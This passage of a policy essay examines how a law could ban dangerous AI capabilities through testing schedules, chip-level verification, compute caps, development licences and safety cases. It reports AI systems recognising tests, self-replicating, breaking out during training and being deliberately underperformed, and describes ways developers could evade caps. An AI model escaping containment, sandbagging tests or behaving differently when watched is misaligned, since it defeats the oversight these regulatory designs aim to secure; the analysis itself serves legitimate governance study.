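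A schedule fixed in months also allows more growth between checks as progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace of progress with an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at twice the pace. On those figures, effective compute grows threefold in six months at the normal pace, which is within a sixfold buffer. At twice the pace it grows ninefold, and a model could go from below the warning threshold to beyond the prohibited level between two reports. Self-improvement is the capability most likely to speed up progress, so checking at fixed intervals is a poor way to detect it.

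OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when to test a model during development. Its two levels, High and Critical, can serve as a warning threshold and an upper limit. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that its models had reached High in cybersecurity, and in August it concluded that they had reached Critical. That gave six months' notice, although the models may have had the skills earlier. A developer that tested only every six months might have found that its models had reached both levels in the same round of tests.

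The same arithmetic applies to the precursor skills in the British draft. The draft gives no number for the interval between tests or for later gains, and leaves both to the home secretary.

### Reinforcement learning

Tests at fixed multiples of compute suit pre-training, where the loss falls predictably as compute rises. They suit reinforcement learning poorly, because a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. In Davidson and colleagues' account of OpenAI's InstructGPT, training on human preferences took about 0.2% as much compute as pre-training. Human judges then preferred the model's outputs to those of a fine-tuned model 130 times the size. This comparison partly overstates the improvement, since the training aimed at exactly what the judges preferred, and the model improved little or not at all on many ordinary benchmarks. Even so, the total FLOP count would barely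 have risen during this training.

Measuring effective compute by the loss on a fixed set of text doesn't help much. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks, and a model can become much better at them without getting better at predicting text. A developer could therefore finish a long stage of reinforcement learning without reaching the fourfold increase that triggers the next test, and only the schedule in months would require one.

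Suppose a ten-week training stage improves a model at a steady rate, by as much as a twentyfold increase in effective compute would. Tests every three months could miss the whole stage. If the developer tests every four weeks and results take a week, the model could improve about 4.5-fold in the worst case before anyone knows. A sixfold buffer would cover that and leave a factor of about 1.3 for later gains. If the stage were equivalent to a hundredfold increase, the model would improve tenfold in the same five weeks, and the buffer would be too small. The developer would then need a result within about four weeks of the last clean test, including the time the test takes.

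Serious tests take time because they involve fine-tuning and long tasks. The practical compromise is to run quick automated tests every few days and save the slow ones for when a quick test's score crosses a threshold. This works if the threshold is low enough and the model behaves the same way on the quick tests as in its ordinary work. The second condition is doubtful because models now often recognise tests.

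Staged testing also examines a copy of the model while the original keeps training. This is safe enough in pre-training, when the model only predicts text. In reinforcement learning, the model may be running programs and using tools in thousands of sessions at once, so it is already in use during training. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began during training, and so did OpenAI's September breach. Even perfectly timed tests would not have prevented either, because nobody was testing the models for the behaviour at the time.

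Developers therefore need to watch the training run as well as test the checkpoints. In 2023 Anthropic planned to do this at its next level of risk. It would log its models' outputs in internal use, including during reinforcement learning, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. A regulator could add a test before the developer first gives a model tools or a network connection, since that is when a dangerous skill can first do damage. The developer knows that date in advance, however quickly the skill later improves.

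### How could an outsider check a checkpoint?

A regulator that relies on tests during training has to know that the checkpoint it receives is the current version of the model being trained. A developer could hand over an earlier, weaker copy, or a model it had trained to perform badly, and continue training the original.

The best-known proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip's work and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip would keep only a hash of that copy, a short code that in practice no other set of numbers would produce and that would reveal nothing about the model.

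The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, containing its settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the weight hashes stored on them. The developer would then have to produce weights that match each hash and show where they belong in the transcript. To check the transcript, inspectors would pick a few pairs of successive checkpoints, repeat the training from the first of each pair, and see whether the result was close to the second. The match wouldn't be exact, because tiny variations in the hardware make every run slightly different.

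All this would happen on a disconnected group of chips that both sides trust, so the developer's data and weights would never leave those chips. Inspectors could also run capability tests there on a verified checkpoint, including tests after fine-tuning. Shavit gives an example of a rule they could then enforce, a legal form of staged testing in which a model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on programming could not be trained beyond a set score.

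The weak point is that a determined developer might forge a transcript. Researchers had already defeated earlier methods for proving how a model was trained. Shavit's problem, which he left unsolved, is harder because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use as much compute again to make a false one. One simple trick is to present a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. That would hide most of the compute and postpone the next test. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate.

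Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts by recording a hash of them on the chips, so that it could not later invent a history to fit the weights the chips recorded. But reinforcement learning, the stage that most needs frequent tests, is also the hardest to verify, because in much of it the model produces the data during training by attempting the tasks. Shavit found no obvious way to extend the method to that case. A developer could presumably still commit to the tasks and the scoring rules, but this would prove less.

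Inspecting enough chips is expensive but possible for the largest runs. Shavit estimates that a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have to submit about 770 of them a year for inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. To give warning before a run ends, he would have inspectors look for smaller runs. The number of inspections rises roughly in inverse proportion to run size, so looking for runs a sixth as large would take about 4,600 inspections a year, still a small share of the chips.

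A more recent proposal relies more on the chips for proof. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes attested training, which yields cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model. It also describes metered training, in which a chip performs only a licensed amount of work and then needs new permission. Combined with staged testing, metered training could pause a run automatically after each stage until the regulator had seen the test results and issued permission for the next. Under a company policy, by contrast, training continues unless the developer stops it.

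Aguirre believes the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version, and compares it with the features that lock a stolen phone. Shavit is more cautious about what such features can prove. A phone thief rarely has a laboratory, but a company or government that owns a chip has time to take it apart, and security specialists generally accept that it could then defeat the protections. His scheme therefore includes physical inspections meant to find the damage such an attack would leave. The chips' records might be enough for a government checking its own companies, but rival governments would probably insist on the inspections.

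Neither proposal deals well with improvements made after the main training run. An improvement that used one per cent of the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about ten weeks. By Shavit's formula, finding a hidden run of that size among ten million chips worldwide would take more than seven million inspections a year. A regulator could know exactly how a developer trained a model and still be unable to detect someone improving a stolen copy in a rented office.

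## Can limits on computing power stand in for a capability ban?

A developer can't know before training what a model will be able to do, but it knows how much compute it plans to use, so a law could cap compute instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that the company that owns the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets, and that a high threshold wouldn't affect small firms because that much compute is expensive.

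A cap on computing power is an indirect way to limit capabilities, so it prevents a prohibited capability only as long as developers need more computing power than the cap allows to produce it.

### MIRI's agreement

The clearest example is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They settled for compute as "an available proxy" for capability and set different rules for training runs of different sizes.

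| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | More than ten weeks |

The last row deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, so the draft tries to limit how much anyone can improve them. Without the separate limit, a developer could take a published model and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning.

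Before a run in the monitored band, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. So the draft still relies on capability tests, but it applies them to models below the size its drafters expect to be dangerous. Officials would also learn from the tests how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

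Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit prevents arguments about wording, but training compute is a less direct measure of danger than a bomb's yield. Yield comes close to measuring what makes a bomb dangerous, while training compute measures how much computation went into a model.

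### Aguirre's higher cap and speed limit

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher, a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the compute behind any output of an AI system. He would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips run at about that speed and would take about four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

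Aguirre wants caps on computing power to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and he doubts that a cap would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap were quite low. He would control that kind of AI through legal liability and safety regulation.

Aguirre's speed limit would apply to running existing models, which MIRI's draft still allows, but it would affect only very large operators. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, runs at about one six-thousandth of that limit.

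Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to count a model's compute. The total includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, if the model was trained on another model's outputs, that other model's training. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that people looked at and discarded. These exceptions make the count manageable, but a developer could exploit them, for example by training dozens of models and keeping only the best.

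### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but its rule is much weaker because it adds duties for models and doesn't forbid them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, and so takes on the extra duties, if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

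The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will be met. The compute presumption makes early notice possible because, as a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains, developers reserve their compute in advance and so can know before the end of training that a model will pass the threshold. *Article 52* also covers a smaller model that turns out to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer would usually learn this from tests, so the two weeks would start only once the model existed.

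The developer can argue that its model, despite meeting the condition, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. This option protects developers of large but harmless models, and delaying the argument until the model is finished does little harm.

A ban couldn't easily copy this rule. If a law forbade training above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer showed that the model would be harmless, the developer would have to prove before training that the model would lack the prohibited capability. That would bring back the forecasting problem the cap was supposed to avoid. MIRI's draft instead lets the technical body exempt kinds of work, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so the decision depends mostly on what the developer is trying to build.

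### How fast does a fixed cap wear out?

As training methods improve, a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *n* years a run at the cap can produce a model as capable as one from a run *g*ⁿ times as large using the original methods. Scher and colleagues take *g* to be 3, and the estimates in Barnett's *The Closing Window* run from 3 to 60. The table shows how threefold and sixfold gains would affect MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

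| Time since the cap was set | Threefold gains: a run at the cap matches | Threefold gains: cap needed to hold capability steady | Sixfold gains: a run at the cap matches | Sixfold gains: cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Two years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Three years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

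After three years, methods would have improved 27-fold at the slower rate and 216-fold at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, a run within MIRI's cap would by then match one well above the level that would trigger the US bill's pause. At the faster rate, officials would have to compensate by cutting the cap to below the level at which the draft starts monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips could complete a run at that reduced cap in less than four days.

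How long a cap lasts also depends on how far below the danger it starts. Suppose a prohibited capability needs *B* times as much compute as the cap allows. With no other change, the cap keeps the capability out for

log *B* / log *g*

years. If *B* is 100, that is about 4.2 years with threefold gains, 2.6 years with sixfold gains and just over one year with sixtyfold gains. Tools and fine-tuning added after the main run use up part of the same margin. If they are worth a twentyfold rise in compute, *B* falls from 100 to 5, and the cap lasts about 18 months at the threefold rate and 11 months at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows *B* for any of the banned capabilities, which is the best argument for starting low.

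These calculations assume steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at the threefold rate, and a regulator might have had little warning.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who concluded that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* is less alarmed, describing efficiency gains as gradual improvements in technique, not attempts to evade the rule. That is a fair defence of a threshold that officials revise regularly, but a weak one of a ban with a fixed threshold, because a model is just as dangerous whether its developer was evading the threshold or keeping up with the field.

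### Capability without the compute

Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even among models from the same company and year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI hasn't published either figure, but if the estimate is right, a cap set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Pre-training loss falls predictably as compute rises only when the training method stays the same, and OpenAI had changed its method.

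Developers can also deliberately stay under a cap. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or spend an unusually large amount of compute when running the model.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can keep much of the larger model's ability while using far less training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that this separates the ability people get in use from the size of the original training run. The threat to a ban is limited, because a cap that kept every model below the prohibited level would leave no prohibited ability to distil. But once one company has broken the ban, or if a large model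 from before the ban is already on the internet, distillation lets many others reach a similar level well within the limit.

Heavy computing at the time of use is harder to deal with, because no stronger model has to exist first. A model can reason for longer before answering, or produce many answers and keep the best. Since training and running can partly replace each other, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of both. With the weight on training set to one, this is

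log *T* + *w* · log *I*,

where *T* is training compute, *I* is the compute used in running the model and *w* is how much running counts relative to training. If *w* is one half, running a model with 100 times as much compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training.

Davidson and colleagues' survey implies that *w* is roughly 0.7 for school mathematics, where picking the best of 100 answers improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would. With that weight, a model trained at MIRI's cap could do as well on those problems as one trained with 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The weight would be different for other tasks, and nobody has measured it for replication or AI research.

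A combined measure would describe capability better, but it would make a poor legal limit. A finished model's training compute is fixed, but each user decides how long to run it, so the same weights could be legal for a user who asks for one answer and illegal for another who asks for a thousand. This may be why none of the existing threshold rules compared in *Beyond Training* attaches any duty to running a model. The paper concludes that compute thresholds help identify potentially powerful models during training but do not govern what happens afterwards.

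MIRI's draft accepts this gap on the assumption that existing models aren't dangerous to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence much. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own rating. That makes the assumption less safe to rely on, though it doesn't show that a model can find better training methods without people.

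### Can a better-designed cap keep up?

The simplest response to improving methods is to lower the cap, and every proposal allows for changes. The treaty's director-general could change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a panel of experts to revise the limits regularly, and Aguirre would let an international agency raise or lower them.

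The EU's experience suggests that regular revision is hard. The Commission must amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it, and can do so without a full new law. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The July version of the law still sets it at 10²⁵. The pressure was probably to raise the threshold so that it covered fewer models. Lowering a cap would be harder still, because it would outlaw training that companies were already planning.

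A regulator lowering a cap also has to know how fast methods are improving. It can find out by testing models trained below the cap, as MIRI's draft allows, but those tests lag behind the latest methods and have the same weaknesses as other capability tests. A regulator that underestimates the gains will set the cap too high and may not notice until a model is more capable than it expected.

Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored because they would need two years to reach the cap. After three years of threefold annual gains, the equivalent limit would be about 0.6 of a chip. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be less feasible.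 Barnett warns that if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, compute limits would probably stop working.

A law can also count the compute from every stage of development, which prevents a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones on paper to stay under a limit. The EU counts cumulative compute, Aguirre includes the compute used to train the larger model behind a distilled one, and MIRI's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft also counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise numbers.

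Counting compute from more stages of training doesn't help much against methods that use little of it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP could receive that much extra training and stay under MIRI's cap, even if the extra training made it as capable as a model five times the size. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models has a similar weakness. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 1% of the original training compute is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit, although the developer would need approval and could use only listed methods.

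The most drastic response is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Scher (2025) explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier draft of the treaty, that progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so banning only one would let progress continue through the other. The published draft's restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. The treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into projects that governments must monitor and projects they must prevent. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

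*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that limits on compute may slow the algorithmic progress that makes those limits less effective, because researchers need chips to test ideas. This effect is strongest for ideas that researchers can test only on large models and much weaker for ideas that they can develop on a few chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They compare the restrictions with American nuclear secrecy, under which information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. The treaty's inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, although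 he and his colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Watching those people will achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

A research ban also has a timing problem, because often nobody knows whether an idea will reduce the computing power needed for training until somebody has tried it. MIRI's draft would therefore have each country set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. This is a sensible precaution, but an idea is even harder to contain than a set of weights, because the researcher who had it can't deliberately forget it.

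### Harmless large models and dangerous small ones

*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for judging a model's risk. Both doubts matter more for a ban than for the EU's presumption, because a ban leaves no chance to correct a mistake.

The Commission's guidelines include an example of a harmless large model. They set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines exclude a model above that threshold if transcribing speech is the only task it can do competently. Under MIRI's draft, a speech model that needed more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body exempted it. Exemptions for narrow work are reasonable, but officials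 would still need to check that the finished model was narrow. A large general model that performed poorly would have no exemption.

Dangerous small models are the more serious problem for supporters of a ban. The European Commission accepts that models below its threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or scaffolding, and can classify such models individually. Under a pure compute cap, a developer that trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP would have done nothing illegal. Legislators could add a capability ban to cover such models, but that ban would again depend on testing finished models.

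How often a cap leads to these mistakes depends on the capability it stands in for. A cap is a poor substitute for a ban on autonomous replication, because Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's trials, is already public and a limit on future training can't affect it. A cap suits a ban on superintelligence much better, since nobody has built it and the companies closest to it rely on enormous amounts of compute. For self-improvement, a cap can delay the first model able to do the research alone. But such a model could then find training methods that need less compute by running for a long time on a few chips, and the training that produced those methods would have been legal under MIRI's limits.

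## What would a licence to train have to require?

A compute cap allows or forbids a training run based only on its size. Licensing officials can also examine the data, methods and precautions before deciding. But licensing prevents a prohibited capability only if developers need permission to train. If they need permission only to deploy a model (to sell it, publish it or otherwise give outsiders access), the model already exists when they apply.

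Most proposals have focused on deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might approve advanced AI, collects early American examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licensing with "pre-deployment risk assessments". Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, wanted guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. A developer could meet either demand while keeping a model with a prohibited capability on its own servers.

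### Permission to train and permission to deploy

The case for licensing development as well goes back to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that a model can be stolen before release, and that the line between development and deployment is blurred because developers use models internally and test them on paid users before release. Some developers may never release a model, and may sell only the inventions it produces. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case that a deployment licence would miss. A model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, but a deployment licence would not yet have required it to ask anyone's permission for that use.

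Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development licence require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They also wanted developers to test models partway through training and to avoid large jumps in capability between generations. They hoped that developers would one day be able to predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and compute, but they did not make a capability forecast a condition of the licence.

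Two existing schemes have been offered as precedents for permits at the development stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before their builders can test them. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that hold certain dangerous microbes or toxins must register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. In both cases officials know what they are licensing, because the microbe is on a list and the aircraft has a design, but an official who licenses a training run doesn't know what the trained model will be able to do.

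American senators have since introduced three bills on testing advanced models: the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) and the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061).

| Bill | Models covered | Main duty | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and accessible to users in the United States | Run an official evaluation and notify a new office, which may take up to 90 days to review the model | Officials can prohibit deployment |
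| S. 2938, September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in Energy Department tests, or face fines and a ban on deployment | Officials report the risks to the developer and to Congress |
| S. 5061, July 2026 | Models that show, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release | Officials offer voluntary guidance |

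None of the three requires permission to train. S. 5616, from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, comes closest to a true licence, with up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model. But it defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the new office could not stop the developer from using the model internally. The bill also requires adversarial testing and security for the weights during training. On a strict reading, however, it covers only models that users in the United States can reach, which would exclude a model still in training because nobody outside the company can reach it. The official evaluation could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, which leaves out self-improvement and replication.

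Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S. 2938, could apply earlier because it treats anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer. Every developer must join the testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for refusing is at least $1 million a day, whether or not the developer ever deploys the model. The Energy Department could therefore ask for a checkpoint during training, but it could not order the run to stop. The bill leaves licensing to a plan that the energy secretary would send to Congress within 360 days, drawing on test results, including those on self-replication and automated AI development. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which tracks the bill, shows no progress since it was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

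S. 5061, the newest bill, is the weakest on this point. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner (2026), described it as establishing a mandatory testing environment before deployment, but the text only obliges the developer to provide access to the model. A company could finish training in January, use the model internally until March, give the NSA a copy and release the model three weeks later, whatever the tests found. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA fails to finish its tests in time.

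Only two of the texts discussed so far would require permission to train. The Sanders and Casar bill would require authorisation to develop advanced models once its pause ended, and MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors' approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What a developer would have to submit

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the company or the activity. Licensing the company can establish that it has competent staff and secure servers, but such a company can still train a prohibited model. To prevent this, a licence has to cover a particular run and expire when the run ends.

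The developer would first have to describe the compute and methods it plans to use at every stage of training. The compute total for pre-training alone would be a poor guide to the model's capability, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability with very little compute. The application would also need to list the kinds of task the model will practise on, what the training will reward, and which tools the model will have. The developer would have to apply again before adding a stage, such as reinforcement learning on AI research tasks. Officials could also tie the licence to particular machines. Keep the Future Human describes chips that work only in a known location and connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of the cluster.

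A licence would also require the developer to forecast what the model will be able to do. The developer would predict the model's score on each test at each checkpoint, give a range around each score, and state the probability that the model will reach the prohibited level. A statement such as "We expect the model to be safe" would not be enough, because nobody could later show it to be wrong. Officials could compare the ranges with the developer's past record. If only 12 of its last 20 results had fallen within its 90% ranges, they would treat the new ranges as 60% ranges and widen them.

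A forecast of this kind can also provide a warning. If a checkpoint scores above its predicted range, the developer has misunderstood its own run, and the licence could be suspended even if the score is far below any threshold. The ranges would have to be wide to avoid false alarms. With ten measurements and 95% ranges, a run that went as planned would have about a 40% chance of at least one result outside its range, if the results were independent. With 99.5% ranges, the chance would be about 5%.

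The testing schedule would have to satisfy the buffer condition, so that a test gives warning before the model can reach the prohibited level. The application would also have to include the rules for stopping the run, since a developer will argue harder for finishing once it has spent most of its budget. Those rules would need to name the person who must act. In OpenAI's September breach, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. A better rule would stop the run automatically if a test result is late, and let it continue only when somebody approves the result. Metered chips, which need new permission to keep running, would enforce this without relying on staff.

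OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes close to specifying how to contain a model during training. It concludes that developers should train leading models without live internet access. OpenAI now runs these models in restricted environments on virtual machines, with the whole cluster cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors its models in most other settings, because the Hugging Face attack showed that isolation alone was not enough. Each stage of development requires a safety review before the next can begin, but OpenAI's own staff and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the reviews. A public licence could require most of these measures and give the decision to proceed to someone with no stake in the model.

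The last part of the application would cover what happens if the model develops the prohibited capability anyway. A regulator can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy, but it can make deletion easier by limiting copies from the start. The application could list every machine allowed to hold weights, set a maximum number of checkpoints, and ban using the model's outputs to train other models until the tests are complete. In July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last copy still in use from one family of models, and such a list should shorten that kind of search.

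The law would also have to settle whether a developer that followed its licence has committed an offence if the finished model turns out to be prohibited. If so, the licence doesn't protect the developer, which then has good reason to hide the result. If not, the law in effect bans only unlicensed training, with a duty to stop, report and dispose of the model. The second version is easier to defend because the developer can obey it, but it relies more on the regulator's judgement, since a careless approval would make it lawful to create a prohibited model.

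### An argument or a number

Officials would also need evidence that the run is acceptably safe, which a safety case presents as an argument. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were still paused after the breach. The paper proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

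The three headings cover whether the company can control the training run, not what the model will be able to do afterwards, which is a serious limitation for a capability ban. *Safety Cases* distinguishes four arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, the measures controlling it are strong enough, it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Only inability would satisfy a capability ban. The other three are reasons for keeping a model that has the dangerous ability, so a developer could write an excellent safety case for a model that the law forbids.

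Safety cases come from industries in which the system exists, at least as a design. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer applying to train would instead have to argue about every model the run might plausibly produce. The writer Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough but thought that carrying them out fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. That seems right for the risks of the training process itself, such as another breakout.

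The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence instead. He calls this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating the odds that it would ignite the atmosphere. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a newspaper report, gives those odds as less than one in three million. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark calculated the danger from a superintelligence at 90%. He argues that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

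A number would let officials compare applications and add up risks that an argument in words could easily hide. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of producing a prohibited model, and the developer has a 2% chance of losing control of such a model. The risk of disaster from that run is one in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the figure that Compton accepted. If a regulator approved 100 such runs, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%.

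The 5% and the 2% are hard to estimate. Physicists in 1945 could work from measurements of how atomic nuclei behave, but nobody has comparable measurements of how a superintelligence would escape control. Two honest companies might calculate 0.1% and 50% for the same run. A regulator could still learn from the disagreement by asking each company which assumption produced its figure. It could reasonably require both forms of evidence, with the safety case setting out the assumptions and the calculation showing how much the result depends on each. But neither can replace the capability forecast, because a developer can produce a low probability of losing control by assuming that the model will be weak.

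### Research on enhanced pathogens

American biologists have worked for years under a rule that depends on predicting what an experiment will produce. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for projects that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a requirement that a panel assess a project before the department would fund it, if officials reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

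A licence to train would need much the same judgement before training starts, and the pathogen rule's record is not encouraging. The panel considered only a handful of projects in its first years. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the department had set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could interpret it differently. The agency funding the research also made the first judgement about whether a project needed review.

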